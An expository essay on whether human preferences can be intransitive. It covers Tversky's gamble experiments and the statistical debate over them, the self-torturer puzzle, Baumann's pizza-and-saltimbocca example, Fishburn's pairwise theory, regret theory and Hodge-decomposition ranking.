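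In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) looked for cycles that the same person would repeat. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 (gamble a) to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00 (gamble e). From each gamble to the next, the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Each gamble had a card that showed the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference of 1/24 between adjacent gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference of 4/24 between a and e and take the better chance. Their preferences would then be a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a.

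He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates on the pairs of neighbouring gambles and on a against e. He kept the eight who mostly chose as he expected and showed them each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. He mixed in other gambles so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers.

Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, and by Tversky's calculations five of the violations were statistically significant. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another explained that he chose the gamble with the higher payoff when the two were close and the one with the higher probability of winning when they were far apart. When Tversky described transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it.

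His second experiment used imaginary college applicants with scores for intelligence, emotional stability and social skill. He screened 36 students, kept 15, and tailored the applicants to each student's sensitivity to small differences in intelligence. About 31% of the possible triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% expected if weak stochastic transitivity held. One student, when faced with his own cycles, said "I must have made a mistake somewhere."

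Tversky selected people who were likely to show cycles. He argued that this didn't matter for his purpose, which was to find out whether he could produce reliable cycles, not how common they were. But anyone counting the results has to take the selection into account, because one significant violation among 18 people is about what chance would produce at the usual 5% level.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, tested regret theory, which predicts that people's choices among certain gambles will cycle in one direction and not the other. They argued that if cycles were just random errors, both directions should be equally common. Cycles in the predicted direction were significantly more common than cycles in the opposite direction.

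But errors can produce one cycle more often than its reverse if some choices are harder than others. Suppose everyone ranks A over B over O, and chooses wrongly 5% of the time between A and B, 5% between B and O, and 25% between O and A. The cycle A over B, B over O, O over A will appear in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.25, or about 23%, of cases. The reverse cycle requires two unlikely mistakes and will appear in about 0.2%.

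The economists Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiments in 1993 and found that transitive preferences with unequal error rates could account for the choices. Some of their estimated error rates exceeded 25%, which is high for people assumed to have definite preferences. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 article that tests another possible source of cycles, concludes that the evidence from Tversky and from Loomes and colleagues was not decisive, because transitive models could also explain their results.

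### The case for transitive rankings

Tversky's statistical test was also flawed. It used a standard chi-square distribution, which can give the wrong significance level when a hypothesis requires probabilities to stay on one side of a boundary such as 1/2. Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one participant's violation was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction.

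They then tested Tversky's data against mixtures of rankings. The participant who chose e over a 85% of the time had also chosen a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%. These rates add up to 2.15. The limit for a mixture of rankings is 2, but a person with such a mixture could easily exceed it by that much by chance in 20 trials per pair (p = 0.34). Only one of the eight participants violated the model significantly. This person chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time, and e over a 75% of the time, for a total of 2.35.

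Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 sets of choices pooled across participants, including May's and those of Loomes and colleagues. Twelve didn't fit a mixture of rankings exactly, and four of those violations were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about five significant violations.

But pooling can hide cycles in individuals' choices. For May's students, the sum is (39 + 57 + 33)/62, or about 2.08, which is close enough to 2 that the excess could be due to chance, even though 17 of the 62 students chose in a cycle. The pooled results show that a population of people with transitive preferences could have made these choices, but not that everyone in these studies had such preferences.

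To get better evidence about individuals, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 University of Illinois students without screening them. The students chose between two gambles at a time, drawn from one of three sets of five: a version of Tversky's set with prizes from $22.40 to $28.00, a set in which every gamble had the same expected value, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches, coffee and paperbacks. They saw each pair 20 times, with other choices in between, and played one of their chosen gambles for real at the end.

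The experiment produced 54 sets of choices, three from each student. Two sets, both from the same student, violated the model significantly, but two or three would be expected to do so by chance. The researchers also simulated 1,000 people whose choice probabilities didn't fit any mixture, and their test detected 77% of them. They drew the simulated people evenly from all the possibilities outside the model, so the 77% is a weaker guide to how well the test detects a person who usually has a ranking and only sometimes has a cycle.

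### Choices that pass the test without a ranking

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that weak stochastic transitivity is a poor test but thinks the triangle inequality has a similar fault, because a person could pass it without ever having transitive preferences. Suppose someone has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ O ≻ A on two days out of three and the reverse cycle on the third. Each fruit again beats the next two times in three, so the three probabilities sum to exactly 2, which the inequality allows.

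The percentages are the same as for the person with three rankings, but the choices on any one day are different.

| Choices on one day | Person with three rankings | Person with two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over O, A over O | 1/3 | 0 |
| B over O, O over A, B over A | 1/3 | 0 |
| O over A, A over B, O over B | 1/3 | 0 |
| A over B, B over O, O over A | 0 | 2/3 |
| B over A, O over B, A over O | 0 | 1/3 |

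Birnbaum therefore wants researchers to record which combinations of choices people make. This helps only if preferences last from one choice to the next. If the person with three rankings drew a new one before every choice, they would choose A over B, B over O and O over A on about 30% of days (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3).

Regenwetter and colleagues treat repeated choices as independent in this way, and they separated similar choices to make independence more plausible. Birnbaum checked their data and found that, for 15 of the 18 students, rounds of choices close together in time were more alike than rounds far apart. Independent choices would rarely produce such a result (p = 0.004). In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered that the tests of independence Birnbaum later developed have unknown false-alarm rates, and that the tests' results don't replicate within the same participant.

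Birnbaum prefers a model in which a person has fixed preferences during each round of choices but sometimes makes mistakes. To measure the mistakes, the experimenter presents each pair twice in the round. If the person errs with probability e each time, the two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. Someone who ranks A over B over O and has this error rate will choose in a cycle about 9% of the time. They will choose in the same cycle in both halves of a round less than 1% of the time, so a repeated cycle is much stronger evidence of cyclic preferences than a single one.

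Birnbaum and Schmidt used this method in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (2009) and found that few people repeated intransitive patterns. They concluded that all their participants could have had transitive preferences. In an earlier study with versions of Tversky's gambles, Birnbaum and a colleague estimated that about 1% of 327 participants truly had cyclic preferences among the three gambles they analysed.

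So Birnbaum mostly agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues about the evidence, though he disagrees with their method. But he points to one student in their experiment who may have had Tversky's cycle. When choosing between neighbours among four of the five gambles, this student chose the larger prize 80% to 90% of the time. When choosing between the gamble with the largest prize and the one with the best chance of winning, the student chose the better chance 80% of the time. The whole pattern appeared in 12 of the 20 rounds. Birnbaum is unsure whether it is real, because he could have picked four gambles from the five in several ways.

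Even if Tversky's cycles were real, his explanation may be wrong. Someone who compares prizes and chances separately, as Tversky proposed, should ignore a chance that is the same in both gambles. Birnbaum reports that 95% of people preferred a gamble that pays $4.25 or $3.25 to one that pays $7.25 or $1.25 when each gamble had a 5% chance of paying its larger prize. When that chance was 95% in both, only 7% did.

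### Newer designs and response times

Other experiments have used options that give people more reason to have cyclic preferences. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries in which each is likely to pay more than the next, and the last is likely to pay more than the first, like the three fruits with nine possible pairs of outcomes. They found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) reports that Birnbaum later argued that changing preferences combined with errors could explain these choices, but that Butler and Pogrebna regarded his results as broadly in line with theirs.

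Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to separate preferences from noise by measuring how long people take to choose. People usually decide more slowly when two options are nearly equal in value, which is also when they make the most mistakes. So if a cycle came from noise, at least one of its choices should be slow.

A reanalysis of two existing experiments on gambles counted a choice as fast if the person made it in less than their own median time. In one experiment, majority choices formed a cycle in about 21% of the possible cases, and every choice was fast in 54% of those cycles. In the other, the figures were 15% and 90%.

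Fast choices alone don't exclude a mixture of rankings, because someone's preference could be strong every day but change from one day to the next. Response times can still help. Suppose the person with three rankings values their favourite fruit at 3 each day, the next at 2 and the last at 1. On two days out of three the apple beats the banana by 1, and on the third the banana beats the apple by 2. The average difference is zero, but the person should choose the banana more quickly than the apple.

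If a person has a utility for each fruit on every occasion, the average differences A − B, B − O and O − A must add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues look for cycles in which choices and response times together show a real preference at every step. They report that a substantial share of the violations of transitivity pass this stricter test, and that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the ones that pass.

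*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* concludes that this settles the debate, but that conclusion depends on how reliably speed reflects the strength of a preference. The response times would be misleading if someone's ranking changed from day to day and they chose faster under one ranking than another for reasons unrelated to how much they liked the options. The paper also needs outside scrutiny, since the university's repository still listed it as an unrefereed working paper in December 2025.

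In one of the two experiments, the original researchers used their own index to classify 18 of 30 participants as intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that the index didn't come from any model of how people choose, and reclassified the participants with established tests. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues don't use the index, so this objection doesn't apply to their analysis.

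Some people may also have no preference between some pairs of options. Most of these experiments forced people to choose, so anyone who was indifferent had to pick at random. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) instead let 308 people in Britain and Germany put off choosing, at an expected cost. Participants saw each of 15 menus five times, without feedback, and each menu had two to four lotteries. The experiment tests whether people become more consistent with practice, and whether their varying choices fit a ranking that allows ties. Either result would make some inconsistent choices compatible with transitive preferences.

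Veit writes that much evidence has accumulated against transitive preferences in people. This overstates the evidence from Tversky's gambles, which researchers on both sides of the statistical dispute now think produce few stable cycles, if any. The claim may prove right for lotteries designed to produce cycles, or for the fast cycles in the response-time data, but researchers still disagree about those.

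### Why a person's ranking might change

When a mixture of rankings fits someone's choices, the percentages don't show why the ranking changes. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who lets a student propose two meeting places and always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and each place beats the next two-thirds of the time. Her ranking of places changes from day to day, but she always prefers a shorter walk. If we include the distance in the description of each option, a single utility function fits all her choices.

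A change of taste can produce a similar mixture. Birnbaum describes someone whose attitude to probabilities gradually shifts during an experiment with five gambles. As one number in the formula for the person's utilities falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the ranking of the gambles reverses. The gambles stay the same throughout. Adding the date to each one wouldn't identify anything about the gambles that the person cares about.

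Choices can also vary when the state and the taste stay the same. If people may lift a 100-gram gold coin and a 105-gram one only once each, they will judge the lighter coin to be heavier about 20% of the time. Someone who takes the lighter coin because of this error still prefers more gold, so splitting "the lighter coin" into two outcomes would misrepresent the mistake as a preference.

An experimenter needs to record more than the choices to distinguish these explanations. Sorting the supervisor's choices by day turns each percentage into 0 or 100. If tastes change gradually, choices made closer together in time should be more alike. Errors of judgement should cause reversals even when the same pair comes up again within minutes, and should become less common if people can weigh the coins on a scale.

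Failing the test for mixtures doesn't prove that someone has a true cycle either. Maurice makes the same cycle of choices among home, Rome and the mountains every time, so his three choice probabilities add up to 3, the highest possible total. He fails only because the test treats "home" as the same option whether or not staying there is cowardly.

The agent that gets tired of fruit it has recently eaten can fail the test just as badly when the offers repeat in a fixed order. If the offers came in random order, its recent meals would be unrelated to which pair came next, and its choices would fit a mixture of rankings. Randomising the order therefore prevents changing states from causing a failure, but it doesn't help with Maurice, whose reasons depend on the pair he is offered.

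Experiments with gambles avoid some of these problems. Tversky's participants knew that only one choice in each session would count, so they had no reason to collect a variety of gambles, and they didn't use up any prizes between choices. But they may have perceived the same gamble differently from one choice to the next. Birnbaum suspects that any real cycles arose because participants couldn't tell discs apart when their black parts were nearly equal. Gamble b would then seem to offer the same chance as gamble a when the two were side by side, but a worse chance than gamble e. If so, the cycle should disappear when the cards give the probabilities as numbers.

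## Cycles that survive redescription, and theories that assign values to pairs

Differences too small to notice can produce a cycle even when people know exactly what is on offer. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between coffee with one small lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three. But they can tell that three lumps taste sweeter than one, and they like the less sweet coffee better. A café pays them a cent per lump. They prefer two lumps to one, because the coffee tastes the same and they earn another cent, and they prefer three lumps to two for the same reason. But they prefer one lump to three, because two more cents don't make up for the sweeter taste.

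Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, gives a longer version in which the drinker earns a cent for each grain of sugar. The drinker always prefers the cup with one more grain, but finds coffee with 10,000 grains so disgusting that $100 doesn't make up for it.

Redescription doesn't remove this cycle, because the options already specify the sugar and the money, which are all the drinker cares about. Unlike Maurice, the drinker doesn't mind which option they turned down, so dividing "three lumps" into separate options according to which cup was rejected would leave the cycle in place.

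The best-known case of this kind comes from Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A person wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000. She tries out the settings and returns to 0. Once a week after that, she may turn the dial up by one and collect $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so every week she seems to have a good reason to take the money. But at 1,000 she would be in so much pain that she would gladly return all $10 million to get back to 0. She therefore prefers each setting to the one before it, but also prefers 0 to 1,000.

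The puzzle seems to be that "a series of rational choices foreseeably leads" the self-torturer to something worse than what she started with (Andreou 2020, *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*). One of three approaches that White (2015) considers in *The Problem of Self-Torture* is to ask when it is rational to revise an earlier intention, such as a plan to stop after ten weeks. This might help her to stop, but it doesn't change her preferences, and defenders of transitivity want to show that she has made a mistake in forming them.

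### Small costs that add up

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that the self-torturer is wrong to think that no turn of the dial changes how she feels. Suppose she tries each setting many times and describes how she feels each time as "no discomfort", "mild pain", "great pain" and so on. Two settings feel the same, in their sense, if she uses each description equally often at both. If every setting felt the same as the next, setting 0 would therefore feel the same as setting 1,000. But she feels nothing at 0 and is in agony at 1,000, so at least one turn must change how often she feels some level of pain.

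This doesn't require her to have very sharp senses. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts can't measure small changes in voltage. But if we raise the voltage slowly from zero, some small increase must change the display from 0 to 1.

Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that two neighbouring settings might seem identical when she compares only those two. Coming straight from 0, she might report "great pain" 51% of the time at setting 750 and 49% of the time at 751, and "very great pain" the rest of the time. If she switched back and forth between 750 and 751, she might give each report exactly half the time at both. Her memory might also blur the two experiences. Neither possibility means that she can go through all the settings without any turn making her feel worse.

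She should therefore think of each setting as a sum of money and a set of chances of pain. At setting 10 she might have $100,000 and an 18% chance of slight discomfort at any given moment, and at setting 11, $110,000 and a 19% chance. She may well decide that the extra $10,000 is worth it, but she can't treat the discomfort as equal at the two settings. Similarly, if the coffee drinker's reports on many separate cups distinguish one lump from three, two lumps must differ from at least one of them.

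Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, object to a similar argument by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. They suggest that the self-torturer might care only about how she feels now, and that her reports at other times don't show that she feels any different now. This would be a stronger objection if she were choosing how to spend the next minute. But she has to live with her choice for the rest of her life, so how often she will be in pain seems to be just what she should care about.

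The argument also leaves open a second version of the puzzle, which Voorhoeve and Binmore take from the philosopher Erik Carlson. In this version, the self-torturer admits that a turn may hurt slightly more but thinks $10,000 is always worth it. Voorhoeve and Binmore think she is ignoring the extra pain because it is small, the same shortcut Tversky expected people to take when choosing between his gambles.

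Another example adapted from Tversky needs only three options. When two applicants differ by one point in intelligence, an employer ignores the difference and chooses the more experienced one. When the difference is larger, the employer chooses the more intelligent one.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z because of their experience, but prefers Z to X because of intelligence. Similarly, the self-torturer ignores the difference in pain when she compares neighbouring settings, but not when she compares setting 0 with setting 1,000.

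Voorhoeve and Binmore don't think this shortcut is always irrational. It saves effort, and in most situations people don't face a long series of choices in which the differences they ignore all go the same way. The self-torturer does, so she needs another method. They suggest that she imagine being at setting 0 and ask how much money moving to each of the other settings would be worth to her. If moving to setting 11 would be as good as receiving $60,000, and she would pay $50,000 to avoid moving to setting 749, she should prefer 11 to 749. The best setting is the one with the highest figure. To avoid using the shortcut again, she shouldn't consider neighbouring settings one after the other, and if the best setting might be close to 0, she should imagine starting from a setting further away.

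This method can't produce a cycle, because it gives each setting a single number. But that would be true even if the numbers were meaningless, so Voorhoeve and Binmore also want her to repeat the exercise from other starting points. If 11 still ranks above 749 when she starts from 1,000, she has some reason to trust the ranking. If it doesn't, she should ask which of her judgements are more reliable and revise the others. Voorhoeve and Binmore are confident that she will eventually reach a consistent ranking. That is plausible for someone who cares only about pain and money, though the method doesn't guarantee it.

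Tenenbaum and Raffman would rather keep her preferences and change the theory. They call avoiding a life of pain a "vague project", because no particular turn of the dial ruins it. Someone with such a project has to do enough to carry it out. They think she may therefore stop at some point even though the next turn, considered on its own, would be better.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that the next turn isn't always better. He compares the puzzle to the paradox of the heap, or sorites. It seems that taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, but if this were true, five grains would be a heap. Philosophers widely agree that it is false, though they disagree about whether the boundary is unknowable or indeterminate. Elson thinks the question of whether the extra money is worth the extra pain has a similarly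 vague boundary.

He illustrates this with an example in which money adds 5 units of utility per setting and pain subtracts about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting. The extra pain from the tenth turn reduces utility by about 4.4 units, so that turn is worth taking, but the extra pain from the eleventh reduces it by about 5.9, so that one isn't. She should stop at 10, and from 16 onwards she would be worse off than if she had never started. A real person couldn't identify the eleventh turn as the mistake, but her uncertainty about where to stop doesn't show that every turn is an improvement.

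Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a case that is harder to answer in this way. Many smokers think that the next cigarette is always worth it, but that a lifetime of smoking isn't worth the disease. Suppose that each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent risk of causing cancer. Every choice is then exactly like the one before, so there is no point at which the next cigarette stops being worth the risk.

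Expected utility theory still implies that these smokers are making a mistake. A hundred thousand cigarettes give a hundred thousand times the pleasure of one, and at most a hundred thousand times the risk. So if a lifetime of smoking isn't worth the risk, neither is the first cigarette. Tenenbaum and Raffman can fairly reply that this is a lot to demand of someone who would enjoy a single cigarette. But the demand follows from adding up pleasures and risks, and the smoker would have to explain why they shouldn't be added.

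### A diner who minds $4 but not $2

Baumann's main example needs only three options and has no vague boundary. Fred is about to buy a slice of pizza for $2 when he remembers he could have a plate of spaghetti for $4. He likes spaghetti much more, and $2 hardly matters to him, so he heads for the restaurant. On the way he thinks of a saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. It is better still and costs only another $2. But then he compares it with the pizza, and the extra $4 does matter to him, so he decides to have the pizza after all.

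Baumann assigns numbers to the differences between the dishes instead of to the dishes themselves:

| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

Fred prefers the first dish in each row because that row's total is positive. The taste column adds up to zero, as it would if each dish had a fixed value for taste. The price column adds up to 0.797, so the cycle comes entirely from how Fred thinks about money.

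Baumann doesn't defend every cycle. He thinks rational preferences must be transitive if only one thing matters, or if several things matter and the differences in each add up straightforwardly. He imagines Kurt, who cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. Baumann calls Kurt irrational, or at least very strange. He would presumably think the same of the person with the apple, the banana and the orange if that person also cared only about taste.

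Voorhoeve and Binmore's account of the self-torturer also seems to fit Fred. He treats prices $2 apart as similar and chooses by the food, except when he compares the cheapest dish with the most expensive. But their remedy doesn't work on his numbers. If we measure each dish against the pizza, the ranking is spaghetti, pizza, saltimbocca. If we measure against the spaghetti, it is saltimbocca, spaghetti, pizza. If we measure against the saltimbocca, it is pizza, saltimbocca, spaghetti. Each ranking is consistent, but Fred would have to change some of his preferences to settle on one.

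He has a good reason to do so. If he buys the saltimbocca instead of the pizza, he has $4 less to spend on other things, whether or not he thought about spaghetti in between. Yet on Baumann's numbers, one difference of $4 matters about 400 times as much as two differences of $2. Baumann stresses that he doesn't mean the familiar idea that each extra dollar matters less to the rich. That idea would still give every amount of money a fixed value, so the price column would add up to zero.

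Fred might feel extravagant if he spent $6 when he could have spent $2. But then he cares about what he turned down, and we can split the saltimbocca into two outcomes as we did with Maurice's weekend at home. Baumann's own defence is that nothing has a desirability apart from comparisons, so we shouldn't expect fixed values behind Fred's choices. This explains how Fred's cycle is possible, but anyone who wants to call his preferences rational still needs to explain why a $4 difference should matter so much more to him than two $2 differences.

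### Cycles and unresolved conflicts

Johanna Thoma's example of choosing a flat makes a better case for cyclic preferences, because none of its comparisons depends on ignoring a small difference. Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, describes the three flats she can afford:

| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | A garden | 5 minutes |
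| B | 70 m² | A skyline, a lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | A brick wall | 30 minutes |

She prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and shorter commute, and A to C for its view and still shorter commute. She can give two good reasons for each preference, and each time she has considered the third feature and found that it matters less.

One response, which Sandmann (2023) suggests in *Irrationality and Indecision*, is that a cycle can be a sign that someone hasn't yet decided how much each feature matters. His example is Sophie, a student who prefers physics to philosophy, philosophy to political science, and political science to physics. She will choose a main subject only once, so nobody can lead her through a series of losing trades. But she wants to justify her choice to herself, and whichever subject she picks, she prefers another.

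This is different from being indifferent among the three, which would let Sophie justify choosing any of them because none would be worse than another. In a cycle, each subject is worse than one of the others, so she can't justify any choice, even if she only requires that no other subject be better. She could ignore philosophy and choose political science over physics, but she would be leaving out something she considers relevant.

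Sandmann describes several ways Sophie might get out of this. She might discover that she likes mathematics more than all three, or decide that she no longer needs a subject that beats all the others. She might also realise that philosophy students can take classes on the foundations of quantum theory, which is what interests her most about physics. She would then prefer philosophy to physics, which would end the cycle. This change of description doesn't let her keep all her original choices, because what she learns about philosophy reverses one of her preferences.

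If none of this works, Sandmann calls her "solidly undecided". He doesn't deny that she may also be irrational, but he thinks irrationality is usually about how well someone's choices serve their interests, whereas indecision is about whether they can justify a choice to themselves.

This seems to describe Sophie well, since she wants a reason that takes all three subjects into account. It is less convincing for someone who chooses quickly between any two fruits and has no further doubts. We can't tell from the cycle alone whether a person is undecided. We would have to find out whether they hesitate over all three options, and whether more thought changes any of their answers.

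Some cycles don't involve conflicting values. Edward gives the example of a princess who must choose between two of three princes and decides to marry the one more likely to beat the other at boxing. In their past fights, A has always beaten B, B has always beaten C, and C has always beaten A. The princess has one simple criterion and isn't confused about how to apply it. Her criterion depends on which two princes she is comparing, and giving each prince his own score couldn't replace it.

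### Fishburn's theory and the bowl of fruit

In 1982, Peter Fishburn published a theory that gives a number to each pair of options instead of each option. The number φ(x, y) measures how strongly the agent prefers x to y. It has to satisfy:

φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x)

The agent prefers x to y if φ(x, y) is positive, prefers y to x if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero. To compare two lotteries, we take every combination of a prize from one and a prize from the other, multiply its φ by the chance of each prize, and add up the results:

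φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) · q(y) · φ(x, y)

Expected utility theory is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y) for some utility function u (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan 2026, *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*). The values of φ around any cycle must then sum to zero, because each utility is added once and subtracted once.

Suppose the person with the fruit has φ(A, B) = 1, φ(B, O) = 2 and φ(O, A) = 3. All three numbers are positive, so the person prefers apple to banana, banana to orange, and orange to apple. They add up to 6, so no utility function fits. But we can still use them to work out, for example, that the person is indifferent between an apple and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of a banana and a 1/4 chance of an orange, because 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0.

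If the person has to choose from a bowl of all three fruits, every fruit is worse than another. Fishburn's theory allows a different answer, which is to choose by lottery. Let p be a lottery that gives an apple with probability 2/6, a banana with probability 3/6 and an orange with probability 1/6. We can compare it with each fruit:

| Compared with | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3/6 × (−1) + 1/6 × 3 | 0 |
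| Banana | 2/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (−2) | 0 |
| Orange | 2/6 × (−3) + 3/6 × 2 | 0 |

The person is indifferent between p and each of the three fruits, so φ is zero for each of these pairs. Any other lottery q is a mixture of the same fruits, so φ(p, q) is an average of these zeros and is also zero, which means the person prefers no other lottery to p.

The chance of each fruit in p is proportional to the strength of preference between the other two. The banana is the most likely because the preference for orange over apple is the strongest. No other lottery over these fruits is unbeaten. If we compare any other lottery with the apple, the banana and the orange, and weight the results by 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6, they add up to zero. Only p gives zero in all three comparisons, so for any other lottery at least one result is negative, which means that fruit beats the lottery.

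An unbeaten lottery exists for any finite set of options and any φ of this kind. This follows from the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player games. The same reasoning gives the best strategy in rock, paper, scissors, where each move loses to another but playing each a third of the time can't be beaten on average.

Calling p the best option would be misleading, however, because it doesn't beat anything either. The person's only reason to choose it over the apple is that some other fruit beats the apple. And if they draw an apple from the lottery, they would then rather have an orange.

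This limits the reply that Brandl and Brandt (2017) give to money pumps in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*. They point out that someone who could choose any lottery over three options would pick the unbeaten lottery and wouldn't be tempted to exchange it. That is true before the draw, but a trader can wait until the draw has left the person with one of the three options and offer an exchange then.

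It works better if people can have the mixture itself. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates voting on four budgets. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. If we use these majorities and the votes on the fourth budget as φ, the unbeaten mixture is 1/6 of A, 1/6 of B and 2/3 of C. The delegates can divide the money in these proportions instead of drawing lots. Dividing doesn't work when the preference is for a whole apple over a whole banana.

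Options that tie with every other option can also cause problems when objects are allocated among people. Becker and colleagues describe three people who will each receive one of three objects, a, b and c, by lottery. Two of them prefer a to b and b to c. The third prefers b to a and a to c, but is indifferent between b and c. For this person, an even chance of b or c ties with every other lottery.

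Suppose the third person holds that lottery. Exchanging it for c would leave them no worse off, and the other two would benefit because they could then share a and b equally. But the third person would then prefer either of the others' lotteries to c. Becker and colleagues prove that, with these preferences, no way of assigning the objects avoids both envy and waste, where waste means that someone could do better without making anyone worse off. They also show that there is always an envy-free assignment that no change could improve for everyone.

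Fishburn didn't think his theory only described mistakes. Becker and colleagues quote him as writing in 1991 that he had long ago "ceased to understand why [transitivity] should be a cornerstone of normative decision theory". His theory gives cyclic preferences a definite structure, but it allows any pattern of choices between pairs of fruit. For ten fruits it uses 45 numbers, one for each pair, so it can fit any 45 choices. We can test it only with lotteries, where the same 45 numbers have to fit every choice the person makes.

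### Regret over what might have happened

Regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden developed, also assigns values to pairs, but the pairs are what someone gets and what they would have got from the other option. Suppose the quality of each fruit depends on which of three equally likely events occurs:

| Fruit | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Banana | 2 | 3 | 1 |
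| Orange | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Someone who takes the apple over the banana does better by 1 in event 1, worse by 2 in event 2, and better by 1 in event 3. The fruits have the same average, so a person who adds up the differences will be indifferent. But suppose one large regret outweighs two small ones, so that a difference of 1 counts as 1 and a difference of 2 counts as, say, 3. The apple's total against the banana is then 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the person prefers the banana.

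The other comparisons work the same way. The banana is better than the orange by 1 in events 1 and 2 but worse by 2 in event 3, so the person prefers the orange. The orange is worse than the apple by 2 in event 1 but better by 1 in events 2 and 3, so the person prefers the apple. This gives B ≻ A, O ≻ B and A ≻ O, a cycle in the opposite direction to the usual one. If the person counted every difference as 1, they would prefer whichever fruit did better in more events, and the cycle would be A ≻ B ≻ O ≻ A.

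Each fruit is equally likely to be worth 1, 2 or 3. The three are therefore identical as lotteries, and in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory an agent would be indifferent between them. But someone who cares about regret needs to know which prizes occur in the same state, so the objects of preference in this example have to be acts, as in Savage's theory.

We can also write the regret into the outcomes. Suppose that missing out by 2 reduces the value of what someone gets by 1, and missing out by 1 makes no difference. If the person takes the apple and refuses the banana, event 2 leaves them with an apple worth 1 and the knowledge that they could have had a banana worth 3, so the apple's value falls to 0. The apple is then worth an average of (3 + 0 + 2)/3, or about 1.67, while a banana after refusing the apple is worth an average of 2. The person prefers the banana, as before.

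On this description, the apple is worth about 1.67 to someone who has refused the banana and 2 to someone who has refused the orange. Treating these as two different outcomes removes the cycle, as it did for Maurice. The two versions predict the same choice from every pair, but they differ in whether regret is something that happens to the person or just part of how the person compares options.

### Taking the cycle out

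We could treat strengths of preference as evidence of an underlying ranking and look for the utility function that fits them best, rather than keep the cycle. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) develops a method for doing this with large sets of comparisons, some of which may be missing. The method takes its name from Hodge decomposition, a technique from geometry that separates a flow into a part that runs downhill and parts that go round in circles.

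Suppose the person prefers apple to banana with strength 3, banana to orange with strength 2, and orange to apple with strength 1. With three options, the cyclic part is the average strength round the loop, which is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. Subtracting it from each step leaves the part that fits a utility function:

| Comparison | Strength | Cyclic part | Utility part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple over banana | 3 | 2 | 1 |
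| Banana over orange | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Orange over apple | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The last column puts the apple one unit above both the banana and the orange, which are level, so we can set u(A) = 1 and u(B) = u(O) = 0. No other differences in utility come closer to the original strengths, as measured by the sum of the squared gaps at each step.

With more options there can be many small loops, and the method removes the cyclic part of all of them together. It also separates these loops from cycles around a gap in the data. Such a gap exists if, for example, someone compares each of four fruits only with its two neighbours in a ring, so that no group of three has been fully compared.

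Repairing the preferences in this way changes them a great deal. The person preferred the orange to the apple and now prefers the apple. They preferred the banana to the orange and are now indifferent between them. They still prefer the apple to the banana, but only a third as strongly. The squares of the original strengths add up to 14, and the cyclic part accounts for 12 of that. If the three strengths had been equal, the person would now be indifferent among all three fruits.

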